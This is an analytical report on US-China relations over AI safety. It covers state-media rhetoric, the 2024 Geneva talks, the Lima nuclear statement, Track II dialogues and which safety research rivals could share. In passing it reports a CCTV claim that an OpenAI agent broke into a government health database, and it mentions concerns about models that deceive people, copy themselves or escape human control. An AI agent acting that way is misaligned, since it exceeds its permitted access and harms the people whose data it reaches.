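Congress has left room for talks, stated principles and incident alerts. Trump made such agreements in the autumn of 2026 without a vote, and the most prominent criticism from Congress was about chips. Congress has not rejected verified limits, because no president has proposed any. The Wolf Amendment shows how legislators could block cooperation for years, but it covers two agencies that are not leading the AI negotiations.

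Congress has narrowed the concessions Washington can offer Beijing, which can affect safety even though the chip bills do not mention it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspected limit on AI would give China a safety benefit of 4 but a loss of 6 in secrecy and progress. Beijing would refuse. If Washington added chip sales worth 3 to China, the total benefit of 7 would exceed the loss and Beijing might sign, but a law that bans the sales rules out that deal. An alert line with a benefit of 2 and a loss of 1 would be worthwhile for China with or without the sales. The chip laws would thus make some deep agreements harder to reach without affecting shallow ones.

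The loss is real only if Washington would otherwise have traded chips for safety limits, and there is little sign that it would have. The administration kept export controls out of its September proposal, and it licensed H200 sales without announcing any safety commitment in return. Many people who want an agreement would also oppose such a trade, because it would give more computing power to one of the developers the limits were meant to restrain.

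## How do Chinese state media and officials describe the rivalry, and does it bind Beijing?

China has no equivalent of the Wolf Amendment, because its legislature does not pass laws that the leadership opposes. The Communist Party also controls the press, so hostile articles in Chinese newspapers usually follow policy. They could still restrict policy later if they shaped public opinion, if their language entered plans that officials have to carry out, or if they made scientists and companies afraid to deal with Americans.

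### How the party makes its message

The party's propaganda department instructs editors on which subjects to stress or avoid and which terms to use. Xi toured the main outlets in February 2016 and told their staff that party media must bear the party's surname. People's Daily, the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, publishes the most authoritative commentaries. Xinhua, the state news agency, writes the readouts (official summaries) of Xi's meetings, and other outlets reprint them. In autumn 2026 the business outlet Yicai and the website of Science and Technology Daily carried Xinhua's text instead of writing their own accounts.

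Chinese official voices took quite different tones in September 2026, after an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. On the 14th the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticized "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Global Times, a tabloid that belongs to People's Daily and has more freedom to be rude, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". On the 15th Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI. Because these voices differ, Beijing can emphasize whichever one suits its next step.

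PLA Daily, the newspaper of the armed forces (the People's Liberation Army), answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs. Its articles on AI are mostly about how to fight.

*The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quiet of the debate to "control, not consent". Uniform language in the press therefore shows what the party wants people to hear, and is poor evidence of what engineers or officials think.

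### Containment and self-reliance

Chinese state media tend to describe the United States as trying to stop China from developing. They seldom describe China as trying to beat the United States at AI. When the two governments held their first AI talks in May 2024, Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* quoted an analyst who said the United States tended to "weaponize AI" to preserve its lead. In August 2026, China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox*, an editorial for foreign readers, accused Americans of distilling Chinese models while blaming China, the same complaint Washington had made about China.

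The charge of containment has a factual basis. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, and Amodei called in his essay for keeping the restrictions to slow China down. He also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, a point the "Cold War playbook" label omitted.

Chinese officials usually present self-reliance as the remedy. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that China must rely on itself in AI and concentrate national resources on core technologies such as advanced chips. That August the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy. The plan contains six "key actions" and eight "major support measures", according to the National Committee on United States-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026). It calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by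 2030.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, contrasts the plan with the previous month's American AI Action Plan, which is full of references to domination. The Chinese plan seems to have China competing with itself. Nobody can measure its adoption targets precisely, but ministries and provinces will still start programmes to show that they are meeting them.

An AI expert from a leading Chinese university gave a similar account at a dialogue in Tokyo in December 2025. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports the expert's view that there is some Chinese interest in artificial general intelligence but that it does not drive party policy. Instead, hundreds of smaller companies compete to sell products with immediate uses. The account is hard to check because Kulacki does not name the expert, and he co-hosted the dialogue for an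 American group that favours cooperation.

### Shared danger, or an excuse to hold China back?

Xi's standard line on AI risk is that people must keep the technology under control. He said so at the White House on 24 September 2026 and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing that May, People's Daily had described AI safety as a challenge both countries faced, like climate change. This shared-risk frame came from the most authoritative sources in the Chinese system.

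The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so officials from the two countries could agree to reduce *anquan* risks while thinking of quite different things. In a 2024 document, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards told AI companies to pay attention to models that could deceive people or copy themselves. It also listed text inciting the overthrow of the socialist system among the main security risks.

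Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected these rules along with statements by scholars and officials in both countries. They found that Chinese and American experts worried about many of the same dangers, including systems that escape human control. But they searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they say their method was not systematic. Their collection shows that the shared-risk frame exists in China, but not how common it is.

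The opposite argument is that Americans use safety as an excuse to hold China back. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Global Times quoted Xin Qiang of Fudan University as saying that governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". On the day of the White House talks, *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relayed a stronger claim from Chinese experts, that the Americans who wanted to slow AI and those who did not were both trying to contain China.

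Chinese state media often combine the two arguments. The Global Times article with Xin's warning also included the line "No winner can escape AI risks" and listed recent accidents at American companies. It attributed winner-takes-all thinking to Washington and presented cooperation as the alternative. A reader could conclude that China should accept rules as long as they do not come from Washington.

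American sceptics see this as a diplomatic campaign. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe Chinese diplomats promoting China's ideas on AI governance at the United Nations. China published its own global governance plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the American Action Plan, though Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, says the timing may be a coincidence. A year later Xi presented a new AI organization at a conference in Shanghai. It had 29 founding members, none a major Western democracy, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

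A government can want influence and also fear accidents. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment judged that China's new AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, had given prominence to experts who seemed sincerely worried about catastrophe. A recent speech by Xi suggested that these experts might be influencing the leadership. Their sincerity doesn't show how much of their advice the government would follow if doing so required China to give something up.

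### Where Chinese writers do speak of a race

Competitive language is easier to find in Chinese plans and party speeches than in statements aimed at foreign audiences. The State Council's 2017 plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and aimed to build a "first-mover advantage". In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was an important means of winning the initiative in global technological competition. Chinese commentators also write of "overtaking on the bend" (弯道超车), a phrase from motor racing.

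Military writers describe the rivalry most directly. China's 2019 defence white paper warned that the armed forces risked technological surprise and a widening gap with the most advanced militaries. Chinese strategists write about *zhizhiquan* (制智权), or command of intelligence, by analogy with command of the air. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, describes how some of them hoped that AI would let China leap ahead of the United States.

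*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) repeats the argument that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. That is defensible if "stronger" means a race for global dominance through superintelligence, but these Chinese texts show that China also describes AI as a contest. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are racing, but toward other kinds of progress. Just Security, a law and policy journal, similarly expects the two national strategies to converge on a contest over productivity and global influence.

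Nobody appears to have published data on how often Chinese newspapers describe AI as a race, or on whether the share of their AI coverage that does so has risen. Any comparison of how much race language the two countries use therefore rests on examples.

### What Chinese viewers and foreign readers get

State media coverage in autumn 2026 does not fit well with the common suspicion that Beijing talks peacefully to foreigners and harshly at home. On 5 October the state broadcaster CCTV published a long report in Chinese from its programme *World Weekly*, which a state news site reprinted as *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026; roughly, "A turning point for China and the US on AI?"). The report praised the new incident channel as an important breakthrough and compared it with the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, said in the report that no country wants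 AI to take over.

CCTV still portrayed AI as dangerous for everyone and Americans as reckless. It told viewers that a US military AI system had mistaken a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material, and that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government health database. The race language in the programme came from the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who said that the United States had to win the military AI race.

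The attacks on Amodei and on American "distilling", by contrast, appeared in English. State media may have wanted to persuade foreigners that Washington was to blame for the lack of cooperation, or to warn American companies. These texts are too few to establish a pattern, and the Chinese edition of Global Times has long been nationalistic.

The English translation also slightly softens Xi's acknowledgment of competition, presenting it as a possibility rather than a fact. In Xinhua's Chinese readout of the White House talks, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump"), Xi says that the two countries do compete in AI and can cooperate even more. The foreign ministry's English version reads, "They may have competition, but they may cooperate even more." *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes the English text alongside Trump's post from that morning.

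### Two accounts of the same meetings

Beijing published its account of the September talks first. Xinhua's readout was on Yicai's website by seven that evening, Washington time, but the White House did not release its fact sheet until late the following night, as Berkowitz reported. For about a day, the fullest official account of what Trump had said in private therefore came from China.

According to Xinhua, Trump said that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. That morning he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The two statements are compatible, since a president can both favour dialogue and oppose regulation, but each government's audience received only the statement that suited that government.

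The name of the technology caused the most visible disagreement. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the agreements on 26 September without using "super intelligence", the name that the White House said both leaders had accepted. A CCTV reporter asked the foreign ministry about the name that day. The spokesperson replied without agreeing to it, saying that China "respects" the American wording and that the parties could discuss the matter further and seek consensus (Zhao, 2026, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, "Foreign ministry spokesperson answers a question on AI").

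By November Chinese editors had relaxed a little. On the 11th the Hong Kong-based broadcaster Phoenix used "super intelligence", in quotation marks, in the headline of *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). The article reported without hostile comment that Bessent wanted an alert channel and an exchange of testing standards. After the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's Chinese readout reported that Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" (Yang and Wang, 2026, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, "Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"). The English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), left that sentence out.

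| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American term and says "AI" |
| Trump's view, 24 September | Leave AI "exactly where it is" | Keep talking and cooperate more |
| Purpose of the September dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Xi's view in Shenzhen | Reported by the press rather than by Bessent | Guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control |
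| Military AI in Shenzhen | Leaders agreed that humans should always be involved | No mention |

The last row matters most. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told the television channel CNBC on 20 November that the understanding on military AI was among the main achievements of Trump's trip. Neither Xinhua version mentions that understanding, although both report that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations. Xi's remark that AI should always remain under human control is close to what Bessent described, and Bessent may have treated it as a promise. It is also possible that Beijing accepted the principle in private but preferred not to discuss its weapons in public.

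In its October report, CCTV reminded viewers that the two leaders had affirmed in Lima in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons and that military AI should be developed carefully and responsibly. Xinhua's readouts did not mention the broader principle that Bessent described. Citizens in Li and Chen's experiments disapproved of a government that abandoned a public commitment, so Beijing would risk less at home by dropping the Shenzhen understanding than the Lima one.

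The two governments also disagreed about what the dialogue could lead to. In Shenzhen, Xi urged coordination on safety, but two months earlier Michael Kratsios had written that talks with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Some differences between the American and Chinese accounts have little to do with AI. The September fact sheet also covered Iran, North Korea and tolls on international waterways, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua dealt with the Middle East, Ukraine and the Korean peninsula in one sentence and gave Taiwan a paragraph. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) noted a similar difference after the May summit, when the White House mentioned rare earths, which American industry needs,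 but the main Chinese readout did not.

### How quickly the tone can change

Three weeks after the Global Times attacked America's "race mind-set," CCTV praised the incident channel. Nothing suggests Beijing had to prepare the public for the change. Experiments on the Chinese public are consistent with this, since vague tough talk did not make citizens less willing to accept restraint.

However, the change was smaller than it looks. State media had attacked containment but never dialogue, and even the harshest September articles left room for an agreement between equals. Global Times experts were still accusing Washington of containment on the day Xi went to the White House. Beijing reached the agreement without first ending the criticism, as one would expect if such language does not bind it.

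The claim that Americans are using AI safety as a pretext to contain China could bind Beijing more tightly if the talks ever turned to verified limits. After years of promoting this claim, Xi would have to explain why he was letting American inspectors help slow China's AI. The claim would carry most weight with party and military elites, whose support he needs more than the public's. He could answer that both countries had accepted the same limit, or that China had proposed it. Neither answer would work well if Washington kept its chip controls and boasted about the deal.

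Washington has not proposed an AI limit that includes inspections, so nobody can tell whether state media's talk of containment would keep Beijing from accepting one. Even without that talk, Chinese leaders would have reasons to refuse inspectors, since secrecy protects both their weapons and their party.

### Plans and money

Beijing has backed its talk of self-reliance with policy and money. In October 2025 the party's Central Committee set much greater self-reliance in science and technology as a main goal of the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. The state-owned Bank of China had already promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for the AI industry. Officials earn promotion partly by meeting such goals, and companies build factories on the assumption that the money will continue. These commitments create the lock-in Pierson describes, and a change of tone in People's Daily would not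 undo it.

A commitment to self-reliance could make a deep agreement harder by reducing what China would concede to get American chips. In the earlier invented example, an inspected limit gave China a safety benefit of 4 and a loss of 6, and chip sales worth 3 made the deal worthwhile. If China's own chips improved until American ones were worth only 1, the benefits would total 5 against a loss of 6, and Beijing would refuse even if Congress had passed no chip law. For now Beijing still wants American chips, since Xi's main requests in September included looser controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained the models that made it famous on Nvidia H800s.

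American restrictions, more than Chinese slogans, gave Beijing its reason to spend on technological self-reliance. The self-reliance slogan and some of the subsidies predate the 2022 chip controls, but Chinese officials saw the controls as proof that the slogan was right. Language and policy have reinforced each other, and it is hard to say how much of the lock-in comes from the language.

### Companies and scientists who stay away

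In July 2026 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, the first such trip in seven years. They met officials, scholars and business representatives, but several leading technology companies refused to meet them, according to *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). The commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, said the companies' refusal was "itself a data point".

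Analysts attributed the refusals to Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy. The companies also had their own reasons to refuse. The commission recommends restrictions on Chinese technology, and it arrived while Washington was accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. Executives who answered its questions risked contributing to new sanctions. The refusals are therefore weak evidence of how Chinese companies would treat a safety team that both governments had approved.

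In early 2025 Reuters relayed a newspaper report that the Chinese authorities had also told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. They reportedly feared that travellers would reveal secrets or that American officials would detain them as bargaining chips. The second fear had some basis, since Canada had arrested a Huawei executive at Washington's request in 2018. The warning did not end contact. Two Chinese scientists joined Senator Sanders's Capitol Hill panel in spring 2026, and Kulacki's group met its Chinese colleagues in Japan.

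Restrictions like these matter most for the third level of depth, which covers incident alerts and the exchange of test methods. Diplomats can agree on a principle, but a government needs engineers to explain how a model failed or how to test the next one. Beijing has also considered export limits on China's most advanced models, according to public reports that Asia Society mentions. The companies' leaders, however, said nobody had pressed them to stop publishing their models. If officials start to treat models as secrets, they will probably treat the tests that reveal a model's weaknesses as secrets too.

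This evidence counts against the idea that public language determines how deep an agreement can go. Xi has described AI as a shared risk more consistently than Trump has, yet his government has kept Chinese experts and companies at a distance from Americans, which is better explained by distrust than by the two leaders' speeches.

American rhetoric about a race may affect the Chinese debate more than China's own rhetoric does. A participant at the 2025 Shanghai conference said that America's Action Plan had made things very hard for advocates of safety guardrails in China. An official there can ask why Chinese companies should accept rules that slow them down if the Americans are racing. China's controlled press makes it hard to find out how many people had the same experience. The adoption targets in China's AI Plus plan would have rewarded speed even without the American rhetoric.

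A dispute over Taiwan could threaten the AI talks more than anything Chinese newspapers write about AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares China's approach to the talks with its approach to past climate dialogues, which it treated as a pillar of the wider relationship. Beijing suspended its climate talks with Washington in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, although neither government had changed its position on climate.

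## Why did the first official AI talks, in 2024, lead to so little?

On 14 May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI. They intended to meet again, but no second round took place. That November Biden and Xi endorsed one sentence about human control of nuclear weapons, and the two governments then held no formal discussion of AI's risks until 2026. The officials involved mostly give reasons other than race talk, though it is a plausible cause because politicians in Washington were already speaking of a race with China.

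### From Woodside to Geneva

The talks grew out of a summit at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. Biden and Xi reached deals there on AI, contacts between the two militaries and fentanyl, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, believes Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, were sincere about needing some cooperation on AI. But he told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a longer process.

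American officials lowered expectations before the meeting. They told reporters they did not want a joint statement, that the talks would not lead to joint research on advanced AI, and that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). Those policies included controls on chip exports. The officials wanted to compare views on the technical risks of advanced systems and on each country's rules. One said the United States was competing with China "to shape the rules of the road", but also wanted to find out whether all countries could accept some of the same rules.

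The American side had therefore ruled out anything beyond talks before the meeting began. Its officials may have feared critics at home, or they may not have trusted China with technical information. Their remarks fit either explanation.

About nine officials from each side attended, The Japan Times (2024) reported. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. It also included officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator, the state planning commission and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

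### Two accounts of one meeting

Each government published its own readout. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" in its *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and said the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China). The Chinese foreign ministry called the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive. It said that the United Nations should take the leading role in governing AI, and that China had taken a stern position on American restrictions. Geopolitechs, which translated the Chinese text, saw "very limited consensus" and no material outcome.

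Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had arrived with high hopes. They said the Chinese officials dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. The newspaper did not name the four, and the only former officials it quoted by name were American, so Chinese participants might remember the meeting differently. Sullivan's verdict in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) was milder. He conceded that the meeting produced no significant results, but thought it mattered that it had happened, and wrote that the two sides had identified important risks that needed more work.

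### Why no second round followed

In August 2024, after the Geneva talks, Sullivan spent 14 hours in meetings in Beijing and said the two governments had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks" (White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024)). They had not arranged one by January 2025, when Donald Trump took office.

Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but its members took a far more laissez-faire view of AI and "didn't seem particularly interested in it". He has a motive to blame his successors, since his own administration had eight months after Geneva to hold another round. But his account fits what happened next. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organization Concordia AI, describes a two-year freeze that ended only with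 Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

A government determined to win a race might well let safety talks lapse, so the freeze fits the weaker claim that race rhetoric makes meetings rarer or later. But the freeze could also have two other causes. A laissez-faire administration would have had little interest in discussing AI safety with anyone, including its allies. Trump also raised tariffs on China to 145% early in his term, and the trade dispute left little room for new dialogue on other subjects.

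### One sentence about nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after the American election, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan had a more ambitious aim in June 2023, when he called for a global accord on the subject, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*.

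The United States had already adopted the principle for itself. In October 2024, a Biden memorandum prohibited using AI to get around the existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons (Nover, 2024, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*). Scharre (2024), a specialist in military AI at the Center for a New American Security, called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear". Yet Sullivan says a statement this simple took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were suspicious of any American proposal to reduce risks. Agreeing would also separate Beijing from Moscow, because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies.

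The leaders promised only that people would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times described this more broadly, as a deal to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which includes the systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and transmit their orders. The promise would still allow software to report incoming missiles to a president, and even recommend a response, as long as the president gave the order. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic. He has proposed more detailed rules for assessing the risks, and wants Britain, France and Russia to accept the principle of human control too.

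Neither the US nor China can check whether the other is keeping its word. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the Lima statement as a mutual declaration that falls short of a formal agreement. Neither government made its restraint depend on the other's, and the diplomats bargained over the timing and setting of the announcement rather than the policy.

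The United States and China probably managed to agree on keeping nuclear launch decisions under human control because neither had to give up a weapon, a chip or a secret, and no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. In 2015, Xi and Barack Obama promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their own companies. That promise was just as hard to check as the nuclear one, and it soon failed, according to Kimmel in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. A government could profit from breaking the hacking promise, but it would gain very little by handing launch decisions to a computer.

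Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China to rate twelve possible topics for an AI dialogue. They thought progress was more likely than not on only two, nuclear risk and the use of new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The group was tiny, and its ratings may partly reflect hindsight, because the members already knew that the nuclear talks had produced something.

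The statement was also easy to defend in American politics. It gave China nothing that a critic could call a concession, and Biden, who was about to leave office, no longer had an election to worry about. But the date is weak evidence that he waited until after the election, because the leaders were in Lima for a summit of Pacific countries that takes place every autumn.

### Election, chips or cross purposes?

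The Biden administration sent middle-ranking officials, refused a joint statement and told reporters to expect little, as an administration that feared looking soft on China might do. But it also held the meeting less than six months before an election and was seeking another in August, at the height of the campaign. Sullivan does not blame the election in his later accounts, although former officials seldom volunteer such reasons.

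Sullivan's own views are a better explanation than fear of voters for the refusal to discuss chips. In September 2022 he said that the United States must "maintain as large a lead as possible" in certain technologies, and the chip controls followed a month later. In *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, a 2026 interview with The Wire China, he still defended that lead as vital to national security. If domestic politics had narrowed the range of deals the United States could accept, one would expect to find a proposal that the negotiators wanted and then dropped. No published account of the Geneva talks describes one. The obvious candidate was a trade of chips for safety promises, and the American officials did not want it.

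China's anger over the chip controls damaged the Geneva meeting. Sullivan says that Chinese officials "naturally" see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued soon after the meeting that the two governments could not fully separate AI talks from the rest of their relationship. Yet Xi accepted the nuclear sentence in Lima while the controls were still in force, so resentment over chips did not stop every agreement. It probably did rule out any that would have limited what China could build.

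Several analysts blame the choice of delegates. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted to end the export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander agree. They also write that the meeting focused on military AI, but neither government mentioned the subject in its readout or listed anyone from its defence ministry among the participants.

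The two delegations differed more clearly in who led them than in whether they consisted of experts or diplomats. Both readouts show that China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator were present, and Chhabra and Center, on the American side, were policy officials themselves. But China put its foreign ministry's specialists on the United States in charge, Geopolitechs noted, instead of the agencies that usually handle technical questions about AI. Even within the ministry, the arms control department coordinates work on AI, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* Beijing's choice suggests that it regarded Geneva mainly as a meeting about relations with Washington. Because each government picked its own delegation, the mismatch was probably as much a result of their different aims as a cause of the failure.

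The American and Chinese governments had considerably different aims for the talks. American officials wanted to discuss the dangers of the most advanced systems. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that China hoped to gain insight and influence from such discussions, and to look like a responsible power. Sullivan thinks Chinese leaders found the risk of losing control of AI rather abstract because they cared more about spreading AI through the economy than about building AGI.

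Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing was so indifferent. He says that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that China's lag in the race is not deliberate. The writer Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that Biden officials had led him to expect little interest in catastrophic risk in China, but that academics and companies raised AI safety before he did when he visited. Chinese engineers' concern may not have reached the people who spoke for the government. If so, a delegation led by technical agencies might have had a better conversation.

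Conflicting aims, made worse by the chip controls, best explain why the Geneva talks led to so little. The effect of race language is hard to isolate because Washington's rhetoric matched its policy. Chinese officials who heard Sullivan speak of a large lead and then saw the chip controls already had enough reason to conclude that the United States wanted to hold China back.

Some former officials would not call the meeting a failure. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, says that talking to China lets Washington see where Chinese AI is going, what has worked and where it is vulnerable (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). If Zhao is right, Beijing wanted much the same from the meeting. Two governments that attend mainly to learn about each other can both be satisfied without agreeing on anything,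 and may have little reason to meet again soon.

### Two plans in July 2025

With official talks suspended, each government published its own position. The White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, and China released its plan for global AI governance three days later. China also proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI.

The American and Chinese plans shared some aims, although the explicit race language in the American title and the timing of the plans made them look like opposites. The American plan encouraged open models for their "geostrategic value", and most Chinese models are open too. Both governments wanted other countries to build on their technology.

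China's proposal was also older than the American plan. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, Beijing had already supported discussing an international institution for AI within the United Nations, as well as a system of tests based on the level of risk. Wasil and Durgin quote both passages. In Geneva, Chinese officials repeated the point about the United Nations. Both governments therefore kept to existing aims in their 2025 plans. Talk of dominance may have weakened Chinese advocates of guardrails, but it did not create the disagreement about what to negotiate and where.

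### What went on without the governments

Scientists, former officials and other specialists from the two countries kept meeting in unofficial talks, known as Track II dialogues. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run one on AI and national security since 2019. It was funded by the Berggruen Institute and Minderoo, two foundations, and held in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. These meetings helped prepare the official talks in Geneva, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. David Edelman, an American participant for seven years, says that "mutual anxiety" about AI's effects unites the two countries more than any other set of issues.

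Around the time of the Geneva talks, another group met in Thailand. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, told DefenseScoop (2024) that such meetings were meant to allow candid discussions that governments might not be able to have. Concordia AI has counted twelve unofficial, or Track II, dialogues on AI between China and the West, so contact continued despite the official freeze.

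Scientists have gone much further than their governments in one of these series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Signatories of its 2024 statement included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI, and the Western researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They warned that unsafe AI could bring "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". In 2023 participants had asked leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted governments to set red lines and immediately shut down any system that crossed them, including all its copies. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross these lines.

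Governments that adopted these proposals would have made substantial progress toward verified limits. The Chinese signatories held senior posts, so the Chinese government evidently did not forbid such ideas. But proving a model's safety to one's own regulator is much easier to accept than admitting a rival's inspectors. The signatories also spoke only for themselves, like the scientists of the Cold War Pugwash conferences.

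In Kimmel's poll, six people involved in Track II work on AI safety rated nearly every topic as more feasible and more urgent than the seven former officials did. This may be because the Track II group understands the dangers better and the former officials understand Chinese negotiators better. People who expect nothing from dialogue are also unlikely to spend years attending unofficial talks.

American and Chinese researchers also went on writing papers together. Scientists from the two countries collaborate more than those from any other pair, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as Americans' most frequent foreign partner, although Americans write most of their safety papers without a foreign co-author. Joint papers at this scale show that talk of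 a race had not made ordinary scientific contact unacceptable.

### What rivals can safely study together

A government that wanted to go beyond talk would have to decide which technical work it could share without helping its rival. Bucknall and colleagues examined that question and identified four dangers:

- Safety research can make AI more capable everywhere. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful.
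- The rival may gain more than its partner does, which matters most to the country in the lead.
- Joint work can expose secrets. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon requires knowledge of such weapons.
- A partner can do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a weakness in software that the two sides build together.

They then assessed four areas of research against these dangers. Verification (ways to check that someone is keeping to an agreement about AI) and shared protocols (common procedures for safety work) looked especially suitable. They did not measure how much good cooperation would do in each area, so an area where cooperation is safe could still be unimportant.

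This kind of sharing has Cold War precedents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. American and Soviet scientists later worked together on methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests.

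The findings complicate the idea that governments should start with shallow steps and move on to deeper ones, because a shallow step can require sharing more sensitive information. Exchanging test methods seems modest, and Singer recommends starting there. But tests for weapons-related abilities are among the most sensitive subjects the two countries could discuss, and he would forbid them to share specialized biological knowledge or their methods for making models disclose sensitive data. Verified limits would bind governments far more tightly, yet research on how to verify them reveals relatively little. American and Chinese scientists could therefore work on inspection methods long before either government would accept inspectors, without either government conceding anything in the race.

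## How did AI talks resume in 2026 while Washington still spoke of winning?

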